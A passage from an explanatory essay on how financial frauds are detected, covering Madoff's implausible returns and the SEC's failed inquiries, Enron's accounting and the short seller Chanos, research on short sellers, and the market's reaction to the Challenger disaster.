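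Madoff also reported very few losing months. In an early submission, which the SEC later published as an exhibit, Markopolos compared Madoff with a similar product that Rampart had run for several years. Rampart's product earned about two-thirds of the market's return with one-third of its risk, and lost money when the market fell. Madoff claimed 80 per cent of the market's return with the same one-third of the risk, and reported only 3 losing months out of 87. Even in good years a share index falls in about one month in four, so a fund run as Madoff described should have had around 20 losing months. By October 2008, according to Sherwood News, Fairfield Sentry had reported gains in 198 of 215 months, and its worst month was a loss of 0.64 per cent. These results were strong grounds for suspicion, though an admirer could again attribute them to timing.

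Bernard and Boyle also ran the strategy on actual index data from December 1990 to October 2008, with strikes 5 per cent above and below the index. Volatility, in the last column, measures the typical size of swings around the average.

| | Average return per year | Volatility per year |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| S&P 500 with dividends | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| Reconstructed strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |

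The fund's average return was believable but its steadiness was not, since the reconstruction was more than four times as volatile. The reconstruction also overstated the strategy's returns, because it priced puts and calls on the same assumption about future volatility. With realistic prices, which make puts more expensive, its return fell by about 5 percentage points a year, leaving it well behind the index. Riskdata, a risk-analysis firm, tried other strikes, option lengths and trading frequencies, and could at best match the S&P 100, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*. Another group, whose work Bernard and Boyle discuss, could reproduce Madoff's record only by assuming that brilliant share-picking added 8.5 per cent a year. Bernard and Boyle replied that anyone who could pick shares so well would not have needed to buy so much protection.

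Madoff's talent could not explain where he found the options, though believers could cite it to answer all of the earlier tests. Fairfield Sentry's investors had read that the puts covered roughly the full value of the shares. SEC staff notes from May 2006 recorded about $15 billion under management. One S&P 100 option contract covers 100 times the index, or about $57,000 in late 2005, when the index was near 570. Insuring $15 billion would have taken about 260,000 puts at a time, along with a similar number of calls. Markopolos listed the unrealistic volume of options among the 30 or so red flags in his submission, and at least two other complaints to the SEC raised the same point.

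Employees of another investment firm thought it inconceivable that Madoff could find anyone to take the other side of the trades if he was buying the options privately from banks instead of on an exchange. They had discussed this possibility in e-mails that SEC examiners found in 2004. If the options did not exist, Madoff was lying about the strategy, however gifted he was. This argument was the closest anyone could get to proof from outside.

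This proof showed that Madoff was lying about how he made money, but not that the profits were fake. Markopolos considered that Madoff might be front-running, which means using knowledge of customers' orders to trade ahead of them. A dealer who knows that a large purchase is about to push up a price can buy for himself first. Madoff's dealing firm handled many orders, so he had the opportunity. Markopolos thought front-running unlikely and a Ponzi scheme "highly likely", but he could not prove which it was from the returns alone.

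Madoff's fee arrangement was odd. Salmon (2008), in *Madoff*, noted from a 2001 magazine profile that the feeder funds kept all the performance fees and Madoff took only commissions on the trades. Hedge fund managers commonly charge at least 1 per cent of assets and 20 per cent of profits, which would be about $510 million a year on $15 billion growing by 12 per cent annually. Giving up that money made sense for someone who needed the feeder funds to keep bringing in cash without asking many questions, but a front-runner might have done the same, so the arrangement was only suspicious.

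Madoff's auditor, Friehling & Horowitz, was a tiny practice in a New York suburb with one working accountant, yet it signed off on the accounts of a firm that claimed to manage billions. A small auditor is not necessarily dishonest, but David Friehling later pleaded guilty to fraud.

### Six complaints and two articles

Markopolos was not the only person who complained to the SEC about Madoff. After Madoff confessed, the SEC's Inspector General, H. David Kotz, whose office investigates the agency itself, searched about 3.7 million e-mails and interviewed 122 people. His office's report, *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), also known as report 509, is more than 450 pages long. Kotz summarised it for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), which lists six substantive complaints.

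| Date | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Not identified in the testimony | A company offered "100%" safe investments, all of which it placed through Madoff |
| 2000, 2001 and 2005 | Markopolos | The returns and the volume of options were impossible |
| May 2003 | A respected hedge fund manager | Nobody could duplicate the returns, and the options trading looked doubtful |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal e-mails | A step-by-step argument that Madoff was misrepresenting his options trading |
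| October 2005 | An anonymous investor | Had withdrawn over $5 million, suspecting a scheme "on a massive scale" |
| December 2006, again in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | Madoff had mixed a client's fortune with his own funds and kept two sets of records |

The SEC's Boston office passed the 2001 version of Markopolos's complaint to the New York office, where Madoff was based. New York turned it down only one day after receiving it.

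The press also reported doubts about Madoff. On 1 May 2001 MARHedge, a hedge fund trade publication, ran an article by Michael Ocrant that survives as Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How*. Ocrant reported that traders, consultants and other money managers could not understand how Madoff had made such steady gains for more than 11 years. Some asked how he could switch billions between shares and cash without moving prices. Madoff replied that "the strategy is the strategy and the returns are the returns", according to Talking Points Memo's *Don't Ask*, published after his arrest.

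Within a week, Arvedlund reported in *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*, an article in the financial weekly Barron's, that Madoff asked his investors to keep quiet about him. She quoted a former investor who thought it naive to take Madoff's stated strategy at face value. Kotz found that the SEC knew of both articles, but neither prompted it to act or scared off Madoff's existing investors.

Ocrant had heard about Madoff's fund from Casey, Markopolos's colleague, so the MARHedge article and Markopolos's submissions were not independent warnings. But the hedge fund manager, the employees writing privately to each other and the 1992 complaint appear to have had no connection to Rampart. In Trend Following, Edward Thorp, a mathematician and investor, describes doubting Madoff's story when he checked a client's investments. He reasoned that buying and selling fairly priced options for the same amount should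 add nothing to returns in the long run, so the options could not explain the steady monthly gains.

### What the SEC did with them

The SEC carried out three examinations (inspections of a firm's records) and two enforcement investigations. Kotz found that the SEC did not properly search for a Ponzi scheme in any of them.

In 1992 the SEC suspected an associate of Madoff's, rather than Madoff, of running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure that the associate's customers got their money back, but it did not ask where Madoff had found the money, which he could have taken from other clients. The examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds most American shares centrally and records which firm has them, but they accepted copies from Madoff himself.

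In 2004 and 2005, SEC teams in Washington and New York examined Madoff at the same time without knowing about each other. The hedge fund manager's complaint had prompted one examination, and the internal e-mails had prompted the other. Both teams looked mainly for front-running, although the examiners who found the e-mails had thought they raised doubts about whether Madoff was trading at all. Madoff told one team that he had already given the same information to the other. Kotz told the Senate that this embarrassed the examiners just as they were ready to confront Madoff with inconsistencies. Both teams also discovered that the investment business made far more money than the famous dealing firm, but no one treated this as a concern.

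Front-running was a reasonable thing to check. If the money was real, it needed a source, and the examiners were more familiar with dealing firms than with fund management. Testing for front-running required knowing which trades had taken place. The Washington team drafted a letter requesting trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the industry body that then supervised brokers, but never sent it because the team thought reviewing the data would take too long.

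Markopolos's 2005 submission went first to the SEC's Boston office, where staff understood it and wanted an investigation. Although SEC offices had a reputation for hoarding good cases, Boston properly referred it to New York. The head of the Boston office wrote to his New York counterpart to stress its importance, and his staff later checked that someone had taken the case.

The New York enforcement staff were relatively inexperienced and doubted the complaint almost at once. Insurance Journal's *Documents Reveal How SEC Botched Madoff Securities Investigations* (2009) cites e-mails, later released by the SEC, showing that an investigator had "some qualms about a self identified independent fraud analyst". The staff turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence and spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether the feeder funds had told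 their investors enough. Madoff gave evasive and contradictory testimony, but the staff accepted his explanations.

SEC staff also had useful data. Their notes from May 2006 show that the agency had one feeder fund's monthly returns since December 1990, the month when the record that Bernard and Boyle later analysed begins. Madoff registered as an adviser in 2006, but the SEC did not examine him in that role afterwards.

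### The outside check

Kotz's experts said the most important step in any Ponzi investigation is to confirm the trading with an independent third party, because someone stealing the money will also forge the records. At the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure to Identify* (2010), the committee's chairman, Christopher Dodd, asked whether a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud, and Kotz agreed that it would. Kotz's staff had compared DTC records with customer statements for particular dates, including the day Madoff testified to the SEC, and saw immediately that Madoff had traded far less than he claimed.

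SEC staff had feared that a request for trading data would bring more than they could review. The reply would have been short, because Madoff was not trading for his advisory customers.

Two outside organizations did answer questions about Madoff's trading. During the New York examination, an assistant director requested the records of certain feeder funds from a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades. The institution reported no activity in the period, but the assistant director took no further action and did not tell the examiners. The enforcement staff later asked the NASD whether Madoff held options on a particular date. The NASD reported that he held none, and the staff did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms with which Madoff said he traded, but decided not to send it.

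Kotz's point about the phone call is a little too generous to the staff, who had received answers that contradicted Madoff and failed to see what they meant. An investigator who expects front-running may read a blank record as a clerical problem or a sign that the trades happened somewhere else. Only someone who has seriously considered that there are no trades will recognise that this is why the record is blank.

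The follow-up audit, the SEC's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations*, also found that examiners never contacted Madoff's clients to check what he said, although several were registered with the SEC and had to keep records.

These half-finished inquiries also helped Madoff raise more money. Kotz found that hesitant investors were reassured because the SEC had looked at Madoff and found no fraud. Madoff himself brought up the examinations when people had doubts.

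### How plain was the warning?

SEC staff faced several obstacles in investigating Madoff. He had served on the agency's advisory committees, and he told junior examiners that he was on the short list to be its next chairman. Supervisors wanted a certain number of examinations finished each year, and when one team asked for more time, its supervisors told it to move on. Different offices held the complaints about Madoff, and nobody reviewed them together.

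Markopolos was also an awkward witness. He had worked for a competitor, had no inside information, and was immodest about his expertise. In passages from the 2005 submission that Skinner (2008) reproduced, he wrote that he was one of very few people in the world with the mathematical background for such products. He told Congress that perhaps one person among the SEC's 3,500 staff understood the strategy, which was almost certainly a deliberate exaggeration. He had also mentioned a reward, and the enforcement staff thought he was after money.

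The submission itself is strong evidence against the suspicion that Markopolos was after a reward. As he pointed out, the SEC could then pay for tips about front-running but not about Ponzi schemes. Congress created a broader award programme only in 2010. If he had wanted the money, he would have argued for front-running, which he had called unlikely. Because he was a rival, the SEC's staff had good reason not to take his word for anything, but they could have checked some of his claims without trusting him.

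In December 2008 Varma, a finance professor, found the submission extremely persuasive in the commentary *Madoff, Markopolos and the SEC*, but Madoff had already confessed, which made it easier to judge. Judgements made before 2008 are better evidence of how clear the warning was. The Boston staff read the same document and understood it. Numerous private firms, with no power to demand records, looked at the same red flags and decided against investing with Madoff. The warning was therefore clear to readers who knew the market, which the New York staff did not.

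Officials could have asked DTC for a list of shares and compared it with a customer's statement without following the option arithmetic or judging Markopolos's character. Even an official who gave the complaint a one in twenty chance of being true should have done this, because it took little effort and the possible loss ran to billions. Kotz found no evidence that corruption or pressure from senior officials explained the failure.

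### December 2008

Madoff's scheme collapsed because he ran out of cash. His statements credited customers with about 10.6 per cent a year, so what he owed them on paper would double roughly every seven years even if they deposited nothing more. He could continue only while new deposits covered withdrawals. According to Medical Economics, investors needed cash in the financial crisis and withdrew more than others put in. By early December customers had asked for about $7 billion, which Madoff did not have. He confessed to his two sons on 10 December, they reported him, and the FBI arrested him the next day. Bernard and Boyle thought the scheme would probably still have been running in late 2009 without the crisis.

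The professionals who had avoided Madoff could do little more on their own. His firm was private, so they could not sell its shares short, and a sceptical fund manager gained nothing by persuading others to stay away.

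## Enron and the short seller's reward for being right

Enron, the Houston energy company, was publicly traded, so anyone who doubted its profits could make money from being right. James Chanos, who ran the New York fund Kynikos Associates, began selling Enron's shares short in November 2000, when most Wall Street analysts were telling investors to buy them. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest American company ever to do so.

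### The arithmetic of a short sale

Suppose a trader borrows 100 shares through a broker and sells them at $50 each, for $5,000. The lender is often a large investor that earns a fee on the loan. If the trader buys the shares back at $20, the gain is $3,000, less the fee and any dividends the lender missed. At $120, the loss is $7,000 plus those costs.

The trader can gain at most $5,000, if the shares become worthless, but the possible loss has no limit because the price can always rise. An ordinary buyer can lose only the $5,000 and can gain without limit. A short position also grows as it loses money, whereas a buyer's losing investment shrinks. At $120, the trader owes shares worth more than twice the original bet.

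Delay is expensive too. The borrowing fee mounts up, the lender can usually ask for the shares back, and the broker requires more cash as security whenever the price rises. A trader who runs out of cash has to buy the shares back at a loss, even if the company collapses a year later.

Many traders who bet against Enron too early would have lost heavily, even though they were right about the company. At the hearing published as *Lessons Learned from Enron's Collapse* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2002), the chairman, Billy Tauzin, said that Enron had inflated its earnings by more than $1 billion in total over 1999, 2000 and 2001. Yet its shares returned 89 per cent in 2000, according to McLean's Fortune article *Is Enron overpriced?* (2001). A trader who sold $10,000 of Enron shares short on the first day of 2000 would have lost about $8,900 by the end of the year.

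A short seller has a strong motive to find bad news that others have missed, and to check it carefully before betting. After placing the bet, the short seller wants everyone else to believe the bad news as soon as possible, whether or not it is true.

### A profit on the day of signing

In 1990 about 80 per cent of Enron's revenue came from regulated gas pipelines. By 2000, 95 per cent came from what Enron called wholesale energy, which was mostly buying and selling gas and electricity, sometimes under contracts that ran for decades.

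Accounting rules required energy traders to use mark-to-market accounting, which meant estimating the market value of these contracts every quarter and counting any change in value as profit or loss. Suppose a company agrees to supply 1,000 units of electricity a year for ten years at $40 a unit, and expects to buy the electricity for $35. It expects to make $5,000 a year, and under older methods it would report that profit each year as it delivered the power. Under mark-to-market, it adds up the expected profits for all ten years, reduces the later ones because money due later is worth less, and reports the total immediately. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, it reports a profit of about $33,600 before the customer has paid anything.

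Nobody quotes a reliable market price for electricity ten years ahead, so the company has to use its own estimate. If it assumes that it can buy at $33 instead of $35, the profit on signing rises to about $47,000. If it assumed $35 and the cost turns out to be $38, the contract is worth only about $13,400, and the company should report a loss of about $20,000. A dishonest company can cover that loss by signing another contract on equally optimistic assumptions. Even an honest company that estimated correctly has already reported most of the profit, so it needs new contracts the next year to show any growth.

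Chanos called Enron's method gain-on-sale accounting, a closely related technique that high-risk lenders used in the 1990s. These lenders reported the expected profit on a loan as soon as they made the loan, instead of waiting for the borrower to pay. When interest rates fell in 1998, many borrowers repaid early and much of that profit never arrived. Chanos had seen such companies before and told Congress that they found it hard to get off this "accounting treadmill".

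The SEC made rulings that let Enron use certain accounting practices but had no procedure for checking how the company applied them afterwards, according to *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs.

Jonathan Weil wrote about the problem in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 September 2000, in the article that Dyck and colleagues credit with starting Enron's exposure. He compared the value of trading contracts on Enron's balance sheet from one quarter to the next and worked out how much of its profit was only an estimate. Enron confirmed the result. In the second quarter of 2000 it had booked $747 million of gains that it had not yet received in cash, against total earnings before interest and taxes of $609 million, so it would have reported a loss without them.

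Weil did not accuse anyone of fraud. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, told him that the contracts lasted two years on average, that the estimates were conservative and that the cash came in quickly. Some of the electricity contracts ran for 25 years, but outsiders could not check the average. Weil's article also covered Dynegy and El Paso, two rivals that used the same kind of accounting.

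### What the filings showed Chanos

A friend pointed Weil's article out to Chanos in October 2000. Chanos's firm had seven investment professionals, none of them a lawyer or a certified accountant, and no dealings with Enron. They began with Enron's annual report for 1999, filed with the SEC.

They first noticed that Enron earned only about 7 per cent a year, before tax, on the money that lenders and shareholders had put into it. Chanos estimated that investors would want about 9 per cent to finance a business as risky as Enron's. On those figures, Enron was losing money in an economic sense while reporting a profit. The 7 per cent was also probably too high, since the accounting brought future profits forward. The gap between what Enron earned on its capital and what that capital cost became the main reason for his bet.

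Chanos's arithmetic did not prove fraud, or even that the shares would fall. Nobody can observe a company's cost of capital directly, and a company that is building new businesses may earn little on them at first. Enron's chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told analysts that its new businesses would eventually return about 25 per cent, so an investor who believed him could accept the arithmetic and still buy the shares.

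Chanos had other reasons for doubt. Enron's footnotes described deals with "related parties", partnerships that traded with Enron and were run by one of its executives. Chanos and his colleagues read these notes repeatedly and could not tell how the deals affected the company's finances. Senior executives were selling large amounts of their Enron shares. Enron also boasted that its new business of trading space on broadband networks could be worth $20 to $30 a share. Chanos was already betting against telecommunications companies, whose shares had collapsed, because they had built far too much capacity.

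In early 2001 he learned from the *New York Times* that Enron was using a little-noticed clause to leave its Californian customers to deal directly with power suppliers, many of which were bankrupt. Those customers had paid Enron a fee to take that risk. One of his analysts remarked that it was "as if Enron can never admit to a losing trade". Several senior executives left Enron that spring.

Chanos believed that Enron's profits were overstated and its shares too expensive, which was all he needed to make money. In his written statement to Congress, he listed three kinds of company he bets against and gave Enron as his example of overstated earnings, not outright fraud.

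He also worked to persuade others. From January 2001 he invited analysts from the big banks to his office to discuss Enron, and in February he presented his case at his firm's annual conference for short sellers. Short interest in Enron began to rise after the conference.

### The reporter's question

Bethany McLean, a reporter at Fortune, published *Is Enron overpriced?* on 5 March 2001. The journalist Scott Sherman writes in *Enron* that Chanos tipped her off in February, although Kurtz's *The Enron Story That Waited To Be Told* (Washington Post, 2002) dates her decision to look at the company to January. Weil, Chanos and McLean were therefore a chain rather than three independent witnesses. The MARHedge article on Madoff similarly went back to a colleague of Markopolos. But McLean added her own evidence by asking people who were supposed to understand Enron how it made its money.

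Analysts could not tell Bethany McLean of Fortune how Enron made its money. Todd Shipman, who analysed Enron's debt for the rating agency Standard & Poor's, laughed and said, "If you figure it out, let me know." His counterpart at Fitch, another agency, asked whether she had a year. David Fleischer of Goldman Sachs, one of Enron's strongest supporters, complained of how little information Wall Street had. Ron Barone of UBS Warburg saw an advantage in the company's freedom to sell assets and report the gains, which he called an enormous source of earnings that Enron could draw on "when and if market conditions require". A sceptic would have worried that Enron could choose when to report a profit.

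McLean also compared profits with cash. In the first nine months of 2000 Enron's operations generated just $100 million in cash, and would have used more cash than they generated without $410 million in tax breaks from employees' share options. Net debt rose by $3.9 billion to $13 billion over the same period. Even so, the shares cost about 55 times the past year's earnings, and 13 of the 18 analysts who followed Enron rated them a buy.

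Enron attributed the missing cash to mark-to-market accounting, which records profits before payment arrives, and Skilling promised that cash flow would soon rise dramatically. He told McLean that people who raised questions had not studied the business in detail and wanted "to throw rocks at us". According to Kurtz, he also called her unethical and hung up on her. Kenneth Lay, the chairman, complained to Fortune's managing editor, and Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer, flew to New York to reassure McLean and her editors.

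Her article described Enron, without identifying a fraud, as a risky company that was hard to understand and had left itself little room for disappointment. The research firm Herold went further and valued the shares at no more than $53.20, according to The Texas Observer (2002), when Enron said they were worth $126.

### The insider's memo

Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001 after only months as chief executive, citing personal reasons. Chanos, who considers a chief executive's sudden departure the strongest warning sign at a troubled company, increased his bet against Enron. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president who worked under Fastow, drew a similar conclusion and wrote to Lay.

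Lay had returned as chief executive and invited employees to send him questions, anonymously if they wished. Watkins wrote her memo the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whistle Blower Recounts Enron Tale* (2006), and left it unsigned in a drop box. She later testified that she "didn't want to risk putting my name on it", *CFO* magazine reported. She then identified herself and met Lay for an hour in late August. She brought documents and a seven-page version of her case. She feared that Enron would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals".

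She could explain the partnerships that had baffled Chanos. Fastow ran one of them, LJM, while he was Enron's chief financial officer, and Enron used it to set up companies known as Raptors. Enron owned volatile investments and did not want to report losses when their value fell, so it made agreements under which a Raptor would cover the losses.

If an investment fell from $100 million to $40 million, for example, Enron would record a $60 million claim on the Raptor and report no loss. But the Raptor could pay only with Enron shares that Enron had given it, so no outsider had taken on the risk. In Tauzin's words, Enron was "merely issuing shares and calling the issuance earnings". If Enron's shares fell at the same time, the Raptor could not pay at all. According to CNNMoney's *Enron's whistle blower details sinking ship* (2006), Watkins told Lay that these deals did not involve a true sale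 to a third party and that the accounting would come back to haunt the company.

No one could have learned all this from Enron's published accounts. Roman Weil, an accounting professor at the University of Chicago (not the reporter of the same surname), told Congress that his co-author had spent some 40 hours on them after the collapse and still could not fully understand them, because Enron had not disclosed enough. Nobody outside the company had all of the evidence in 2001. Watkins knew how the deals worked but had no reason to tell a short seller. Chanos knew that the business earned too little, but he could not explain the footnotes. McLean had found that the people who vouched for the company did not understand it.

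Lay had Enron's usual law firm, Vinson & Elkins, look into the memo, although the firm had advised on some of the deals. Meanwhile, he told the press there were no accounting problems, according to Salon's *Ken Lay* (2002). The public first heard of the memo in January 2002, when congressional investigators found it among Enron's papers.

Watkins was a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, since she reported wrongdoing to Lay, the man best placed to stop it. But he also had more to lose than almost anyone from admitting it. Time's *Person of the Week* objected that she "never really blew a whistle", because she wrote to him and not to a newspaper, and warned him about other employees who might talk. She still worked at Enron when the memo became public. Her lawyer said nobody had retaliated against her, but an acquaintance told a reporter that colleagues had made her feel an outcast.

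### Why the professional watchers missed it

Chanos's incentives differed sharply from those of most other people who studied Enron.

| Who | Source of income | Gain from exposing Enron | Risk in exposing Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller | Falls in share prices | Large and direct | Heavy losses if the shares kept rising |
| Bank analyst | A bank that wanted Enron's business | Some reputation | The bank might lose Enron's fees |
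| Rating agency | Fees from companies whose debt it rated | Some reputation | A downgrade might cause the collapse |
| Auditor | Fees from Enron | Little | Losing a large client |
| Reporter | A publisher | Reputation | Complaints, lost access and embarrassment |
| Insider | Enron | None | Job and friendships |

The Senate committee's staff looked at 15 analysts at major Wall Street firms, all of whom were recommending Enron's shares when news of its financial misdeeds first came out in October 2001. Three weeks later the SEC was investigating, Fastow had gone and Enron was correcting four and a half years of accounts, but ten of the 15 still recommended the shares. Enron regularly sold securities to raise money, and the analysts' employers wanted to handle those sales.

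Conflict of interest only partly explains the analysts' failure. Chanos thought they were hopelessly conflicted, but he also told Congress that they were "not stupid people" and had noticed some of the same troubling signs as he had. Enron's managers had a ready answer for each one. Several analysts conceded to him that nobody could analyse Enron and that buying it was a matter of trust. One thought that the company was understating its profits. An analyst who recommends the same share as everyone else also won't be the only one who was wrong if it collapses.

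The rating agencies rated Enron's debt investment grade until four days before the bankruptcy. The Senate staff thought the agencies did not share the analysts' particular conflict of interest and blamed them for a lack of diligence, especially for not asking probing questions. That may be too kind, since the companies they rate pay them fees. The agencies also had a legitimate reason to hesitate, because lenders and trading partners react to a downgrade, which can destroy a company that might have survived. But Shipman's joke to McLean suggests that the problem began earlier, since his agency kept calling the debt safe although he could not say how Enron earned the money to repay it.

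Arthur Andersen, the auditor, saw the deals and certified the accounts. Bevis Longstreth, a former SEC commissioner, told Congress that a firm like Andersen has two clients, because it checks the accounts for shareholders but sells consulting to the managers whose accounts it checks. Chanos blamed managers more than auditors, whom he compared to getaway drivers who had not committed the crime themselves. He cited a 1998 *Business Week* survey of just under 200 finance chiefs, in which 55 per cent said that they had refused a request to misrepresent results and another 12 per cent said that they had complied.

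The SEC, which had no fees to lose by challenging Enron, did not review any of the company's annual filings after 1997, even though Enron was growing quickly and changing its business.

Chanos told Congress that short sellers or financial journalists had exposed almost every major fraud of the previous decade. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the count by Dyck and colleagues, which covers much of the same period, does not support him. In that count, short sellers and journalists together account for 42 of the 152 externally detected cases, and auditors, whom Chanos dismissed as archaeologists rather than detectives, account for 16.

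His interest in Enron's fall was equally obvious, but, as with Markopolos, others could check some of his claims without trusting him. The 7 per cent return and the executives' share sales were in public filings. A short seller who invents bad news also risks a heavy loss if the market finds out, whereas none of the ten analysts lost their own money merely by recommending Enron for too long.

### Did the warnings shorten the fraud?

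Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997, so the false accounting had been going on for more than three years when Weil's article appeared, and it continued for another 13 months.

The warnings could have hastened Enron's collapse by lowering its share price. Short selling and sceptical articles push a price down, and Enron's shares lost about half their value between January 2001 and the day Skilling resigned. The Raptors depended on the share price, and by that summer traders were saying that a further fall could leave Enron short of cash because of terms it had agreed with its partnerships.

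But other things were also pushing the price down. Investors had turned against telecommunications, which accounted for billions of dollars of Enron's claimed value, and gas and electricity prices fell that summer. The trading business was weakening too, with its profit margin before interest and taxes falling from 5.26 per cent in early 1998 to 1.65 per cent in the third quarter of 2001, according to a banker cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Financial Troubles Reached Core Trading, Marketing Operations*. After Enron's trading website closed, competitors took over its trades within about a day, with almost no effect on prices. David Sokol, who ran a rival energy company, told Congress this showed that Enron could not have been making much money on those trades.

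McLean said in 2006 that Enron would have gone bankrupt even if she had not written her story, according to Talking Biz News' *Fortune's Bethany McLean talks to media about her role in Enron scandal*. The next year she called the article a "tipping point" that led to further investigations, according to the student newspaper The Observer's *Author calls Enron a 'human tragedy'* (2007). Both accounts may be right if the article made others look harder at a company that was already failing.

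Her 2006 view seems closer to the truth. The early warnings probably brought the collapse forward by months at most, and perhaps not at all. Watkins's memo is even less likely to have hastened it, because the losses Enron announced in October came from partnerships that could no longer pay and would have run out of money even without the memo.

The published warnings could still protect anyone who acted on them. Representative Joe Barton of Texas told the hearing that his son, a recent business graduate, had studied Enron for about a week and advised him not to buy the stock because the company had no assets. Barton bought shares anyway as the price fell, thinking each time that it could go no lower, and lost all the money he invested.

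## How often short sellers are right, and what limits them

Famous successes such as Chanos's bet against Enron can't show how often short sellers are right, because hardly anyone remembers a failed bet against a sound company. The answer also depends on what counts as right. A short seller can profit from a false report, or lose money on a company that really is cheating, as anyone who bet against Enron too early did. A fine or a prosecution is stricter evidence, but it comes late, and Dyck and colleagues estimate that two in three frauds never come to light.

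### Bets placed before the bad news

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that were caught misrepresenting their accounts. Abnormal short interest, the amount above what one would expect for a company of that kind, rose steadily in the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose more steeply when the misconduct was severe. Many short sellers evidently knew or suspected that something was wrong.

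Karpoff and Lou also found that frauds were discovered sooner when short selling was heavier. Short sellers may have helped expose the frauds, or they may have been drawn to the clumsiest ones, which would soon have come out anyway. The paper's other result is easier to interpret. Short selling held down the inflated share prices of companies that misstated their earnings, so people who bought before the misstatement came out overpaid by less. If a fraud would have pushed a $50 share to $70 and short sellers kept it at $65, each buyer would lose $5 less per share when the truth came out.

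Every company in this part of the research was guilty, so an official can't tell from the results how likely a heavily shorted company is to be fraudulent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 large companies are committing fraud, in line with the estimate by Dyck and colleagues. Suppose also, using invented figures, that short sellers bet heavily against 40 per cent of the fraudulent companies and 10 per cent of the honest ones, which makes 40 fraudulent companies and 90 honest ones. Fraud would be about three times as common among these 130 companies as among large companies generally, but more than two-thirds of the 130 would be honest.

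Many of those 90 bets might still be good. A short seller may think a company is honest but overpriced, or that its product is about to go out of fashion. High short interest is therefore a reason to read a company's accounts carefully, but it is weak grounds for accusing the company of wrongdoing.

### The market's verdict on Challenger

The Challenger disaster offers a test of how quickly traders can work out who is to blame for a failure. The space shuttle broke up at 11:39 a.m., and the Dow Jones news wire reported it at 11:47. By 11:52 so many people wanted to sell Morton Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading in its shares. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, reconstructed that day trade by trade for the shuttle's four main contractors.

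| Contractor | Supplied | Share of sales from NASA | Largest fall in first hour | Fall by end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18.2% | 6.0% | 11.9% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 11.9% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11.0% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.5% | 5.1% | 2.1% |

All four stocks fell sharply at first, and Martin Marietta fell furthest. Thiokol kept falling, but the other three had recovered most of their losses by the close. The next day's *New York Times* reported that there were no ideas yet about the cause, and the Rogers Commission took more than four months to publish its findings.

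Thiokol depended more on NASA than the other companies did, but Maloney and Mulherin argue that this doesn't explain the size of its fall. Based on the companies' shares of sales, worry about lost shuttle work alone should have made Thiokol fall about twice as much as the others, or roughly 4.5 per cent. Its actual fall wiped about $200 million off its value. The accident later cost the company some $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, perhaps $40 million in profit given up on repairs, and perhaps $150 million on a booster contract for which it stopped bidding. The total of $207 million is close to the fall in market value, though the two largest items are rough estimates and the calculation is easier to make once the answer is known.

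Maloney and Mulherin think that traders picked out Thiokol within minutes. *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, a separate study of the contractors' shares, says they did so "within days". That is the safer claim, because the size of the falls alone would not have identified Thiokol at half past twelve. A random guess among four companies would also be right one time in four, and traders who knew something about rockets may simply have thought the boosters were the most likely cause.

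Nobody has found out who knew. Maloney and Mulherin searched the records for sales by Thiokol's insiders that day and found none, but the engineers who understood the O-rings were too junior to have to report their trades. Trading on the knowledge was also worth surprisingly little. Together, everyone who sold Thiokol between the accident and the trading halt avoided a loss of about $114,000. Buying the other three companies' shares as they fell and selling them at the close would have made about $24,000 on $4.5 million.

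The trades came from all investors, only some of whom were short sellers. More importantly, the market reacted to an explosion that millions of people had seen. Share prices may be a good guide to who was at fault after an accident, but they gave no warning of this one, although Thiokol's engineers had been worried about the seals for a year or more. On the day before the launch, analysts at the stockbroker Kidder Peabody were still enthusiastic about the company.

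### Accusations in public

Activist short sellers are easier to assess than anonymous traders because their published reports can be checked. Most are individuals or very small firms with far too little money to push down a large company's price by selling, so they rely on persuading its shareholders to sell. In a sample of campaigns against American-listed companies, the short sellers earned an average of 18.2 per cent over three months, after borrowing fees and an adjustment for risk. Investors evidently took the reports seriously, and the price falls lasted beyond the first day.

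It is much harder to say how many accusations were true. When Nathan Anderson announced in January 2025 that he was closing Hindenburg Research, the best-known activist firm of recent years, he said that regulators had charged nearly 100 people, civilly or criminally, at least partly through its work. That is a lot for a firm with about a dozen employees, but the count is Hindenburg's own and covers charges, not convictions. Calculating an accuracy rate would also require knowing how many people the firm accused who were never charged, and how many of them had done nothing wrong.

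An accusation can take years to settle. In August 2024 Hindenburg accused Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, of manipulating its accounts and evading export controls. The company's auditor resigned that October, but a committee appointed by the board reported in December that it had found no evidence of fraud. According to Law Street Media's *When Wall Street’s Watchdogs Become the Suspects*, Super Micro acknowledged in a November 2026 filing an SEC subpoena on matters that Hindenburg had raised. Prosecutors have separately charged three people associated with the company, but not the company itself, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips to China. Someone judging Hindenburg's report would probably have rated it lower in early 2025 than they would now, although a subpoena does not prove wrongdoing.

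### When the attack is the fraud

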